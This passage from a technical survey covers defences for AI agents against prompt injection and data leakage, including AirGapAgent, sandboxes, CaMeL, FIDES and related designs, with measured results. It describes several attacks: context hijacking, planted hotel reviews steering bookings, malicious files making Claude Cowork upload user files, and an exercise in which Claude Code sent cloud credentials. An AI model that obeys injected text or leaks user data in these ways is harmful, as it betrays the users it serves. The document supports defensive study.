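The remaining option is to keep private data away from the model that deals with outsiders. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes how an agent could do this when the data it may share depends on the task.

In this threat model, a user's agent talks to a third party, such as a restaurant, to complete a task. The agent holds a profile of the user, and the context determines which parts are appropriate to share. For example, a medical history is appropriate to share with a doctor's office but not with a restaurant. This idea comes from *contextual integrity*, a theory that defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information for a given context.

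An attacker posing as the third party can exploit this dependence. For each fact, there is some setting in which the agent ought to share it, so the attacker only has to convince the agent that the setting has changed. Bagdasarian and colleagues call this *context hijacking*. They assume the attacker knows the agent's design, its prompts, the user's task and the names of the fields in the profile, but not what the fields contain. The attacker can't alter the prompts or the task, and can ask only one question.

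AirGapAgent deals with such a request in four steps:

1. The user states the task, for instance booking a table at a particular restaurant.
2. A first model, the minimiser, reads the task and the user's profile and selects the fields that the task requires. The third party has not said anything yet.
3. A second model talks to the third party. It has only the selected fields.
4. If the third party asks for something else, the agent can pass the request to the user, who may approve it.

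Let $t$ be the user's task, $U$ the full profile and $q$ the third party's question. An ordinary agent's answer is $A(q, t, U)$, so the same model receives both the question and the full profile. AirGapAgent's answer is $A(q, t, M(t, U))$, where $M$ is the minimiser. Since $q$ is not an input to $M$, nothing the third party writes can change what $M$ selects. An attacker who takes complete control of the model that answers still gets no more than $M(t, U)$, unless the user approves a further request.

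Bagdasarian and colleagues tested this on 20 invented user profiles. In their main test, each profile had 20 fields and the agent carried out six kinds of task. They measured protection as the share of inappropriate questions on which the agent gave nothing away. *Utility* here has a narrower meaning than in AgentDojo: it is the share of appropriate questions that the agent answered correctly. Under attack, the results were:

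| Model | Private data protected, ordinary agent | Private data protected, AirGapAgent | Utility, ordinary agent | Utility, AirGapAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 45.2% | 96.7% | 98.2% | 87.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.6% | 92.0% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4 | 31.4% | 86.8% | 100.0% | 88.9% |
| Mistral Large | 34.8% | 90.9% | 96.4% | 89.6% |

When the third party asked its questions plainly, the ordinary Gemini Ultra agent protected 94.4% of the private data, so the attack cut its protection by about half. With the air gap in place, the attack lowered protection by only half a percentage point. The air gap also reduced utility, because the minimiser sometimes withheld a field that the task required.

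These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and current ones would probably resist the attack better. That matters less than usual, because the limit on what an attacker can get depends on the minimiser's judgement, not on the second model's resistance. In this multiple-choice test, a leak counted only if the minimiser had let the field through, so every remaining leak began with a mistake at step 2. Gemini Ultra had an advantage over the other models because it also generated the labels for which fields were appropriate to share.

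A model may also guess what it hasn't been told. Bagdasarian and colleagues note that an email address can often reveal a name or gender. On the full set of 26 fields and eight tasks, AirGapAgent protected 93.2% of the private data in multiple-choice questions but 84.2% when it answered in its own words. The second test was stricter because it counted any answer except a refusal as a failure, even a wrong guess.

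How well the minimiser selects depends heavily on how precisely the user describes the task. When the researchers told it only the general area, such as "recommendations", average protection fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even though the third party asked plainly and did not attack. For holiday ideas, protection fell from 95.0% to 53.2%. A request to book a named hotel for certain dates is a much better basis for an airgap than a request to help with a trip.

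AirGapAgent protects private data but doesn't improve the advice the user gets. A hotel that learns only the user's name and dates can still falsely tell the second model that its street-facing rooms are quiet. The advice may even get worse, since the model is less likely to check for noise if it hasn't been told that the user sleeps badly.

### Sandboxes and permitted destinations

A *sandbox* is an environment in which a program can use only the files and network connections the surrounding system allows. Web browsers have long used sandboxes to confine the code on web pages. Coding agents need similar limits because they run commands on a developer's computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user for permission before most actions. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention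 to each one as they saw more. In late 2025 the company added a sandbox, which reduced permission requests by 84% in its internal use.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why the sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. An agent with free network access could send out the user's login keys, and one that can change any file could alter the system to regain network access. The operating system enforces both limits on the commands Claude Code runs in the sandbox, whatever the model outputs. Network traffic has to go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of permitted domains, which starts out empty.

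The sandbox is off by default and applies only to commands that Claude runs in the computer's shell. Claude's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside it, as do local programs that connect Claude to other services. Sandboxed commands can read most of the computer's files, including those that hold credentials, unless the user restricts them further. If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, often after asking the user, though users can disable these retries. Anthropic states in the documentation that the sandbox is "not a complete isolation boundary" and suggests a container or virtual machine for anyone who wants to confine the whole program.

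Even a boundary that works as designed can let data out through a permitted destination. Anthropic learned this from Claude Cowork, its desktop assistant for office work. Cowork runs its commands in a virtual machine and can contact only approved domains, which had to include Anthropic's own service. Outside researchers reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was approved.

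Anthropic concluded that permitting a destination means permitting everything anyone can do there. It changed the proxy to accept only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token, which rules out uploads to other accounts. The travel assistant would have the same problem with a booking site that lets guests message hotels. An attacker who had listed a hotel on the site could receive the user's itinerary as a guest message.

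The case also bears on where to spend effort, because Anthropic says the standard components in its products, such as virtual machines and containers, held up, while the part that failed was a proxy it had written itself.

Limits on the files an agent can read and the destinations it can reach work regardless of who gives the instruction. In an internal exercise in February 2026, one of Anthropic's researchers tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included instructions to send out cloud credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions. The model's own defences had nothing unusual to detect, because the request came from the user. Anthropic says only limits on the environment would have stopped this, by keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the transfer.

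### Tests of isolation in open-source agents

People who run an agent on their own computer have to rely on whatever isolation its developers built in. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, May 2026) tested four popular open-source agents: OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant with access to files, email and other accounts; IronClaw, a security-focused version; Nanobot, a version with as little code as possible; and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a protective container.

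Operating systems give each program its own memory, which other programs can't read. None of the four agents isolated its tools this way. Every tool's output went into one shared context, so text that one tool fetched could influence how the model used the next. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call a context with only the data it needs. They think this is feasible, but they found no agent that did it.

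They then ran up to 16 attacks against each agent and counted an attack as successful if it worked within three attempts. All 16 worked on OpenClaw, 11 on NemoClaw and seven each on IronClaw and Nanobot, although some attacks did not apply to the last two. Two attacks worked on all four agents. In one, a person allowed to message the agent obtained another user's data. In the other, the agent sent messages to outsiders it had no reason to contact. Only NemoClaw stopped the agent from fetching arbitrary web addresses.

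Sandboxing did better. Nanobot, with its optional sandbox switched on, blocked all five attacks on protected files, settings and secrets. IronClaw and NemoClaw each blocked four. Minor mistakes in their protections let one attack change IronClaw's configuration and one extract NemoClaw's standing instructions. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, blocked none.

The attackers in these tests sent messages to the agent or supplied an add-on for it, so they had more direct access than someone who posts a hotel review. The main tests used an open-weight model, Qwen 3.5. When the researchers repeated the attacks on IronClaw with GPT-5.5, most still worked, some after changes to the prompt, but they could not steal another user's data within their budget. A better model can therefore make some attacks harder, but the system still lacks a boundary between users.

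### Restricted modes in ChatGPT and Chrome

Most people can't configure a sandbox, so some makers offer restrictions as a setting or build them into the product. OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal ChatGPT accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as an optional setting for people at unusual risk, such as executives and security teams, and says most users don't need it.

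Lockdown Mode restricts the routes by which ChatGPT could send data out. It turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads, and it may stop ChatGPT from showing images in ordinary answers, since loading an image sends a request to whoever hosts it. Browsing becomes close to a data diode that lets public documents in and nothing out. It uses only copies of web pages that OpenAI has already stored, and requests for those copies never leave OpenAI's network, so an attacker can't learn anything from them.

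It also has the weakness of such a diode, because an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and make an answer wrong, according to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*. Nor does OpenAI guarantee that no data will leak. In workplace accounts, for example, administrators decide which connected apps stay on, and OpenAI advises them not to enable actions whose effects an attacker might see. The setting doesn't affect the network access of Codex, the company's coding agent, which has its own list of permitted domains.

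Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode because it removes one part of the trifecta, the route for sending data out, with fixed rules that injected text cannot override. He considered this the easiest of the three parts to restrict without making the system much less useful. He also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings do not protect robustly against a determined attempt to steal data.

Losing the live web seriously limits a travel assistant, though. OpenAI says that search results in Lockdown Mode may be limited or out of date, and that shopping agents don't work on personal accounts. Stored pages can help a user choose a neighbourhood in Lisbon, but neither they nor a fully disconnected agent could show which hotels have rooms left for the conference or what those rooms cost today.

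Google's design for the agent in its Chrome browser lets the agent use the live web but limits which parts it can reach. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists for each task. The agent may read from sites on the first list, and may also click and type on sites on the second. The lists consist of *origins*, the units browsers already use to keep websites from reading one another's data. A separate check, which receives no web content, determines whether a site is relevant enough to the user's task to go on a list.

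If a page includes a frame from an origin on neither list, such as an advertisement, the browser doesn't show it to the model. The agent can pass data only to sites on the second list. It can open an address that the model composed only if the address is already publicly known, which keeps data from leaking through web addresses. The user has to approve a purchase or complete it personally. In the first version, from December 2025, Google tracked only the second list and planned to adjust the rest after seeing how people used the agent.

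For the Lisbon request, these limits would keep a hijacked agent away from the user's bank and webmail, which have nothing to do with finding a hotel. They would help less on the booking site. Parker lists user reviews among the places where injections can appear, and a booking site usually serves its reviews from the same origin as its prices, so an agent allowed to read room rates there can read the reviews too.

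## Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

When a booking site serves its prices and reviews together, the designer can't disconnect the agent from one without losing the other. But the designer can let the system read the reviews while preventing them from influencing which tool calls it makes. Several published designs do this, and they differ in how much of what the agent reads can affect what it does next. The strictest allow no effect.

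A fuller version of the Lisbon request shows the differences. Suppose the user asks the assistant to book the quietest hotel in Lisbon under €150 a night for 10 to 13 March, and to email the details to a colleague, Ana, whose address the user supplies. The assistant has to read reviews, any of which could contain planted text, then choose a hotel, pay for it and email Ana.

### Choosing from a fixed menu

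Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the strictest design the *action selector*. Developers write a list of possible tool calls in advance, some with blanks for details such as a city or a date. The model reads the user's request, picks an entry and fills in any blanks. Software then runs the call and shows the result to the user without giving it to the model.

For the Lisbon request, the model would receive only what the user typed. It would pick the hotel search and fill in the city, dates and price limit, and the user would get a page of listings and reviews. Text planted on that page couldn't steer the agent because no model would read it, though it could still mislead the user. The agent also couldn't identify the quietest hotel, so it couldn't book a room or tell Ana anything.

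The action selector suits services with a short list of predictable requests, such as a customer service chatbot that can fetch a link to the customer's last order or open the password settings. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider it for an assistant that searches a user's files. They conclude that most of the work would shift to the developers who write the commands, and that the assistant would lose most of its ability to search by meaning, which is the reason for using a language model.

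### Fixing the plan before reading

A *plan-then-execute* agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, and software permits only the calls on that list. For the Lisbon request, the plan might be:

1. Search for hotels in Lisbon under €150 for 10 to 13 March.
2. Fetch the reviews of the hotels found.
3. Book ______ for those dates.
4. Email ______ to Ana.

The model fills in the blanks after reading the reviews. A planted review can't make it open the passport scan or write to a stranger, because neither call is in the plan. This property is called *control-flow integrity* in computer security. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it for agents as requiring every tool call to follow a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information.

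However, an attacker can still influence the contents of a message even when the plan is fixed. The model that fills in steps 3 and 4 has read the reviews, so a planted review can determine which hotel it books and what Ana reads. The email could contain a link to a fraudulent payment page, and Ana would have little reason to doubt the link because the email comes from a colleague. If the model has also read the user's calendar, private appointments could end up in the message.

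Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. A planted calendar entry can't change the recipient or add another call, but it can rewrite the whole body of the email. They also warn that steps that look harmless can do damage in combination. For example, if an agent can only find and move files, an injection could still get it to copy sensitive ones to a public network drive.

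A fixed plan can also make an agent much less useful. In *DRIFT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write a plan for each AgentDojo task, with a checklist for the details of each call, and then held the agent to both. Attack success fell from 30.7% to 2.1%, but the share of tasks the agent completed without an attack also fell, from 63.6% to 43.2%. The losses were concentrated in tasks with three or more tool calls, probably because longer tasks are more likely to produce a result that the plan does not cover. For instance, the plan above has no step for raising the limit if every hotel under €150 is full.

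Li and colleagues then let the agent depart from its plan. Extra calls that only read data went through automatically, while a second model checked whether any other extra call matched the user's intent. The completion rate recovered to 58.5%, but attack success rose to 5.4%. A third model, which removed suspicious instructions from tool results, brought attack success down to 1.4%. The agent regained most of its flexibility, but its security again depended partly on models recognising an attack.

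### A planning model and a quarantined model

In a plan-then-execute agent, one model both reads the reviews and fills in the blanks. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting these jobs between two models. The *planning model*, which Willison calls the privileged LLM, receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never reads untrusted text. The *quarantined model* reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes material between the models.

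The planning model has to use results that it must not read, so the controller passes them by name. It stores each result under a label such as `$VAR1` and gives the planning model only the label. The Lisbon request would go like this:

1. The controller gives the user's request to the planning model.
2. The planning model tells the controller to search for hotels and store the result as `$VAR1`.
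3. The controller runs the search, stores the listings and reviews, and tells the planning model only that the search has finished.
4. The planning model writes a question for the quarantined model: which hotel in `$VAR1` is the quietest?
5. The controller replaces `$VAR1` with the stored text and runs the quarantined model, which reads everything and names a hotel. The controller stores the name as `$VAR2`.
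6. The planning model tells the controller to book `$VAR2` and to send Ana a short message containing `$VAR2` and the dates. The controller fills in the name when it makes each call.

The planning model has booked a hotel without receiving its name. The label `$VAR2` works much like the question mark in a parameterised SQL query.

An injection in a review can take over the quarantined model completely, but the attacker then controls only `$VAR2`. That is enough to get the wrong hotel booked. Unless software checks that `$VAR2` is the name of a listed hotel, the attacker can also put other text there, which Ana would receive. The risk is greater if the planning model has the quarantined model draft the whole email, because the attacker can then control every word. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the draft can include any private data the quarantined model was given.

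In Willison's design, the planning model can react to the reviews only through answers that software has confirmed belong to a fixed set, such as yes or no. If several guests mention that the quietest hotel closes for renovation in March, the planning model won't find out unless its plan included a question about closures.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets raw text reach the planning model would undo the protection. The user also sees the quarantined model's output, which might persuade them to copy private data into an attacker's website.

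For a booking assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest either this design or a plan written as a program. They also suggest letting the agent see when the user is free but not calendar event descriptions, which outsiders can write. In a related pattern called map-reduce, a separate model reads each document, so text in one document can't affect how a model reads another.

### A plan written as a program

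Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a gap in Willison's design. Suppose the user wants to send the itinerary to the conference organiser, whose address is on the conference website. The planning model would tell the quarantined model to find the address and the controller to send the itinerary there. An injection on the website could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The controller would still follow the steps the planning model chose, but it would send the itinerary to the attacker.

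The DeepMind researchers closed this gap with a system called CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"). Willison (2025) accepted the criticism in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* and wrote that CaMeL was the first defence against prompt injection he had seen that claimed strong guarantees.

In CaMeL the planning model writes its whole plan as a program, in a restricted version of the programming language Python. A simplified program for the Lisbon request might be:

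```
listings = search_hotels("Lisbon", "10 March", "13 March", max_price=150)
hotel = ask_quarantined_model("Which of these is quietest?", listings)
booking = book_hotel(hotel, "10 March", "13 March")
send_email("ana@example.com", booking)
```

The planning model writes a program from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before any tool has run. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then executes the program. The program can include alternatives, such as a second search with a higher price limit if the first finds nothing. Untrusted data can affect which alternative runs, but it can't add a new one.

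The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) calls these the value's *sources* and *readers*. In the program above, strangers can write parts of `listings`, so the interpreter treats `listings` as untrusted, and `hotel` too, because it was derived from `listings`.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy, a short function that examines the tool, the arguments and their records to allow or deny the call. A policy for email might require a trusted recipient who is permitted to read everything in the message. Ana's address passes because the user supplied it. The organiser's address came from a web page, so it fails, and the assistant would have to ask the user before sending anything there. If `booking` contained a passport number that only the user and the hotel may read, the policy would also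 block the email to Ana.

The policy for bookings is harder to write because the hotel's name always comes from untrusted listings. A policy that required a trusted name would block every booking, so the designer has to either let untrusted text influence the choice or ask the user to confirm it. CaMeL cannot check whether the quarantined model picked the quietest hotel, and Narisetty and colleagues note that its developers explicitly chose not to address text-to-text attacks.

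The design can also improve privacy. Reading text is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be smaller and might run on the user's own computer. The company that runs the planning model would then receive the user's requests but not their emails or calendar.

The interpreter checks a call only when the program reaches it, so the assistant might search for hotels and read hundreds of reviews before a policy blocks the booking. Nikolaou and colleagues built an extension that checks the program before it runs. It builds a simplified model of every path the program could take and looks for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planning model gets a description of the problem and tries to repair the plan. The extension can also check rules about a whole task, such as that the agent must eventually close every support ticket it opens.

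### What CaMeL costs

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

With weaker models, the same protection lowers task completion and raises token use much more. In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini. With no attack present, it completed 30.0% of tasks, compared with 63.5% without a defence. Li and colleagues measured about seven times the tokens with the same model. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's slowness to writing the program, rewriting it after errors and making extra calls to the quarantined model.

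GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and current models write far better programs. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a multi-agent version of CaMeL on five models and found that the loss of utility tended to shrink as models improved and was modest for the strongest.

The overhead also depends on the kind of work. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied CaMeL to 17 tasks in which an agent operates a computer through its screen. Input tokens rose by 64%, but output tokens rose about 35-fold, from 13,120 to 456,105. Part of the increase came from functions that describe the screen in words for the program to use.

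CaMeL's fixed program and its policy checks stop different attacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with the policy checks turned off. With MiMo-v2.5 as the model, 138 of 141 attacks that altered data but not the plan succeeded. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer of the user's tasks. A designer who adopts the two-part structure without writing policies therefore gets only part of the protection, and policies that are too strict can make the agent nearly useless.

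The same reruns exposed a weakness in the fixed program. One task asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model had no access to the file's contents, so it wrote a loop with an instruction for each available tool. The program never changed, but the file's contents determined which tool calls it made. With policy checks off, two injections succeeded this way.

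Tasks like this are close to what Costa and colleagues call data dependent. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call them *context-dependent*. Their review of 78 papers on prompt injection, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, found that existing benchmarks mostly leave such tasks out. This omission favours defences that isolate untrusted text, so CaMeL's 77% may overstate how much everyday work it can do. Li and colleagues tested several defences on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks. All of them did poorly, and CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini completed none of the tasks.

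Narisetty and colleagues write that if a user tells the travel assistant to do whatever the organiser's latest email asks, the current solution is to have the user approve the action. They add that nobody has a principled account of which tasks of this kind can be made secure.

### When untrusted text arrives as the request

These designs all treat the user's request as trusted, but it can contain an outsider's text. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found can insert such text or, as Willison warned in 2023, someone can trick the user into pasting it in. The planning model would then plan the attacker's task.

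Another of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' patterns, *context minimisation*, limits the damage by having software remove the request from the context once the model has turned it into a tool call. The model then writes its reply from the result alone. In their example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a large discount. The model turns the message into a database query for current offers, and the attempted persuasion is no longer in the context when it writes the reply.

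In a hotel search, this would remove a planted sentence telling the model to favour a particular hotel. It would also remove the user's wish for a quiet room, unless the search has a field for noise. The planted text can still influence the search itself, because the model reads it at that point.

Untrusted text can also be treated as a request when one agent passes work to another. Suppose a coordinating agent has one agent search for hotels and another send messages, and CaMeL protects all three. The coordinator stores the hotel summary as an untrusted value, which its planning model never reads. It then inserts the summary into a sentence telling the messaging agent what to send. The messaging agent treats the whole sentence as its user's request, so its planning model reads any text planted in the summary as an instruction.

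Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering* and demonstrated it with three agents running on GPT-5.2. The user asked the agents to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. Text planted in the applicant database led the messaging agent to also email the summary to an outsider. The attack did not change the other two agents' programs.

Multi-CaMeL gives agents one channel for instructions and a separate one for untrusted values, which the receiving agent handles by name. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The benchmark's attacks evidently seldom exploit the weakness multi-CaMeL is meant to fix, so 0.2% is not a good guide to how often attacks aimed at that weakness would succeed. These tests used no security policies,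 so the results concern only control of the plan.

### Separating applications

An assistant may also use apps from different companies, which have no reason to trust one another. In an ordinary design, the apps' descriptions and results all share one context. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gave each app its own model, memory and computer process. A central hub decides which app should handle a request, and apps can communicate only through it. Ordinary software in the hub passes on messages in a format declared in advance, and the user must approve the exchange.

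In one test, the user installed two ride-hailing apps, one of them malicious, and asked for the cheapest ride. When the apps shared a context, the malicious one got the model to add $10 to the other's fare. IsolateGPT prevented this because the malicious app's instructions reached only that app's own model.

Isolation also helped when there was no attacker. A user told a health app about recent heart surgery and later asked a travel app to book a flight. The travel app requested "personal information" without saying what kind, and the shared system gave it the medical details. IsolateGPT asked the user before sharing anything, and when the user refused, the travel app had to request the details it needed.

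Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks using GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% led to a permission request, always with a warning, so at most 7.6% could have succeeded if the user had approved every request. Claude Code's users approved most permission requests, so designers shouldn't assume that a warning will stop everyone.

IsolateGPT matched the shared system's accuracy on benchmarks its developers chose, and its overhead was under 30% for about three-quarters of queries. In Wen and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 6.25% of tasks, which they blame on its rigid way of carrying them out. IsolateGPT also leaves attacks within a single app to other defences, so it wouldn't stop a planted review in a booking app from influencing what that app books.

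### Separating memory between levels of agents

AgentSys, built by Wen and colleagues, lets the agent decide its next step from what it has found but limits what it can read. They first measured how much an attacker gains when injected text stays in the context for more steps. In undefended AgentDojo runs with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the injection arrived with the first result, 15.4% with the second, 5.9% with the third and 0% with the fourth.

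In AgentSys, a main agent creates a temporary worker agent for each tool call. Before the tool runs, the main agent specifies which fields it wants back, such as a hotel's name, price and noise rating. The worker reads the raw listings and reviews, but not the user's request or the rest of the conversation. It returns the fields, and the system discards everything else the worker read. The main agent can then decide what to do next, such as searching again if no hotel is quiet enough.

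A worker may need more tools to find an answer. If a tool could have outside effects, a separate model that sees no tool results checks the proposed call against the user's request and a list of earlier calls. If this model rejects the call, another model strips the tool result of any text that looks like instructions, and the worker tries again, up to a fixed limit.

With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, AgentSys reduced attack success from 30.7% to 0.8%. When no attack was present, it completed 64.4% of tasks, compared with 63.5% for the undefended agent. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to a shorter, cleaner context. Without the checking and cleaning models, attack success was 2.2%, but completion fell to 56.1%. The full system used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent. When an automated attacker adapted its text to the defence, attack success rose to 2.1%.

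Unlike Willison's planning model, the main agent in AgentSys reads the values it gets back, so an attacker could put an instruction in the field for the hotel's name. The software accepts any answer that is valid JSON, a common format for structured data, and doesn't enforce the requested fields. The main agent's own tool calls also bypass the checking model, so if a returned instruction steers the main agent, nothing in AgentSys examines the resulting call. The low attack rates show that this rarely happened in the tests, but the structure doesn't rule it out.

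### Choosing a design

The choice of design depends mainly on what the task needs from the untrusted text. If the agent doesn't need to read the text, an action selector is simple and safe. If the agent needs a value from it, such as a hotel's name, it can refer to it by a variable name, and policy checks can control where the value goes. If the text has to determine the next step, the designer needs something more flexible, like AgentSys, or a person who approves the step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns, since one is unlikely to be enough.

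| Design | What it blocks | What it leaves open | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Any influence of tool results on the model | Misleading text that the user reads directly | The agent can't use anything it finds |
| Plan fixed before reading | Tool calls outside the plan | The details of each call, including the contents of messages | Completion fell from 63.6% to 43.2% in Li and colleagues' test |
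| Planning and quarantined models | Untrusted text reaching the planning model | Any value the quarantined model returns, including a recipient's address | More complex software, and a planner that can't react to what the agent finds |
| Program with policy checks (CaMeL) | New tool calls, and values going where a policy forbids | Bad choices that the policies allow, and misleading answers | 77% of tasks against 84%, and about 2.8 times the tokens; much more with weak models |
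| Context minimisation | Text in the request influencing the final reply | The tool call made from that request | The reply ignores anything the tool call left out |
| Separate applications (IsolateGPT) | One app steering another or taking its data without permission | Attacks within one app, and requests the user wrongly approves | Under 30% overhead for most queries, but only 6.25% of AgentDojo tasks completed |
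| Separate memory (AgentSys) | Raw tool results reaching the main agent | Instructions hidden in the fields that workers return | About four times the tokens, with no loss in completion |

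## Tracking where data came from and blocking unsafe tool calls

CaMeL can check where a value came from because its interpreter keeps a record for every value. Computer scientists worked out general rules for such records in the 1970s. An agent can follow these rules and still choose each step after seeing the last result, without committing to a whole program in advance. Ordinary software tracks what has influenced the model so far and blocks any tool call that this history makes unsafe.

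### How labels combine

A *label* is a mark attached to data that records who could have written it and who may read it. In the simplest scheme, each piece of data has an integrity label, either $\mathbf{T}$ (trusted) or $\mathbf{U}$ (untrusted), and a confidentiality label, either $\mathbf{L}$ (low confidentiality, or public) or $\mathbf{H}$ (high confidentiality, or secret). The symbol $\sqsubseteq$ orders labels from less to more restrictive:

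$$\mathbf{T} \sqsubseteq \mathbf{U}, \qquad \mathbf{L} \sqsubseteq \mathbf{H}$$

Untrusted data ranks above trusted data because fewer actions may depend on it, and secret data ranks above public data because fewer people may see it.

When a model or tool produces new data, the software labels it with the *join* of its inputs' labels. The join, written $\sqcup$, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each input's label. If $z$ comes from $x$ and $y$, then $\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$. For example, $\mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{U} = \mathbf{U}$ and $\mathbf{L} \sqcup \mathbf{H} = \mathbf{H}$. An ordered set of labels with joins like these is called a lattice. A hotel recommendation based on public reviews and the user's private calendar gets the label $(\mathbf{U}, \mathbf{H})$, because strangers may have influenced it and outsiders should not see it.

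Two levels of confidentiality are too coarse for documents that some colleagues may read and others may not. A label can instead list the people allowed to read the data. The join is then the intersection of the lists, because a result should go only to people who could have read everything behind it. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, a summary of both gets the label

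$$\{A,B,C\} \cap \{B,C,D\} = \{B,C\}$$

An integrity label can likewise list everyone who could have written the data. The join is then the union of these lists, since A, B, C and D could all have influenced the summary.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to reply to the unanswered emails in his inbox. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't yet allowed to know them, has emailed to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the software will not let it reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply.

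The join rule is conservative. It would also hold back a reply to Marco that mentioned no sales figures, because software can't determine which parts of the context a model used.

### How FIDES tracks labels

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft in 2025, applies these rules to an agent that plans as it goes. They started from the basic agent loop and gave the whole conversation a single label, the join of the labels of all its messages. This is secure but very restrictive. Once the travel assistant reads one hotel review, its conversation becomes untrusted, and for the rest of the task it can't book a room or take any other action that requires a trusted context.

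FIDES avoids this by passing results by name, as in Willison's design, but only when the planning model has to be kept from seeing them. For the Lisbon request, it works like this:

1. The software labels the developer's instructions and the user's request as trusted and public. The conversation starts with that label.
2. The planning model requests a hotel search. The tool returns its result with a label on each field. The booking site's own reference numbers might be trusted, for instance, while the reviews are untrusted.
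3. The software compares each field's label with the conversation's label. A field that wouldn't make the conversation's label more restrictive goes straight into the context. The software stores any other field in a variable, and the planning model receives only the variable's name.
4. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. The answer goes into a new variable, labelled with the join of everything that fed it. (FIDES can treat a yes-or-no answer more leniently than free text.)
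5. If the planning model needs to read the stored text itself, it can open the variable. The conversation then takes on the variable's label, and some tools may be out of reach from that point on.
6. When the planning model requests a tool call, the software fills in the variables. The call has the label of the conversation in which the model chose it, while an argument filled in from a variable keeps its own label. The software checks these labels against the tool's policy, and runs the call only if it passes.

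Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the agent change its plan after reading untrusted text, but the agent then loses access to some tools. Because of the default label in step 1, FIDES treats a passport number that the user types into the request as public unless the developer chooses a different label.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies:

- **Trusted action.** A consequential call may run only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted. With $\ell_f$ for the label of the call and $\ell_i$ for the labels of its arguments, the integrity part of $\ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n$ must be $\mathbf{T}$.
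- **Permitted flow.** A call that sends data may run only if everyone who will receive the data is allowed to read it. If $R$ is the set of recipients and $S$ the set of permitted readers, then $R \subseteq S$.

The permitted-flow policy limits what an email can disclose and to whom, but it doesn't stop an injection from triggering one. Designers can also combine the two policies so that a call has to pass only one of them. An agent may then send data to someone who isn't on the list of readers, but only if no untrusted text could have prompted it to. Security researchers call this *robust declassification*. For example, the user can tell the assistant to send a private itinerary to Ana, but text in a hotel review can't trigger that disclosure.

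Applied strictly, the trusted-action policy would block every booking in which reviews determined the hotel, so Costa and colleagues tested a looser version that checks the call but not its arguments. Under this version, a planted review can't cause a booking the user never asked for, though it can still influence which hotel gets booked. The looser rule would also accept an email address that a quarantined model had found on a web page. CaMeL's recipient check closes this gap. In a later version from the same group, the designer specifies which arguments must be trusted (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*).

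### What the checks guarantee

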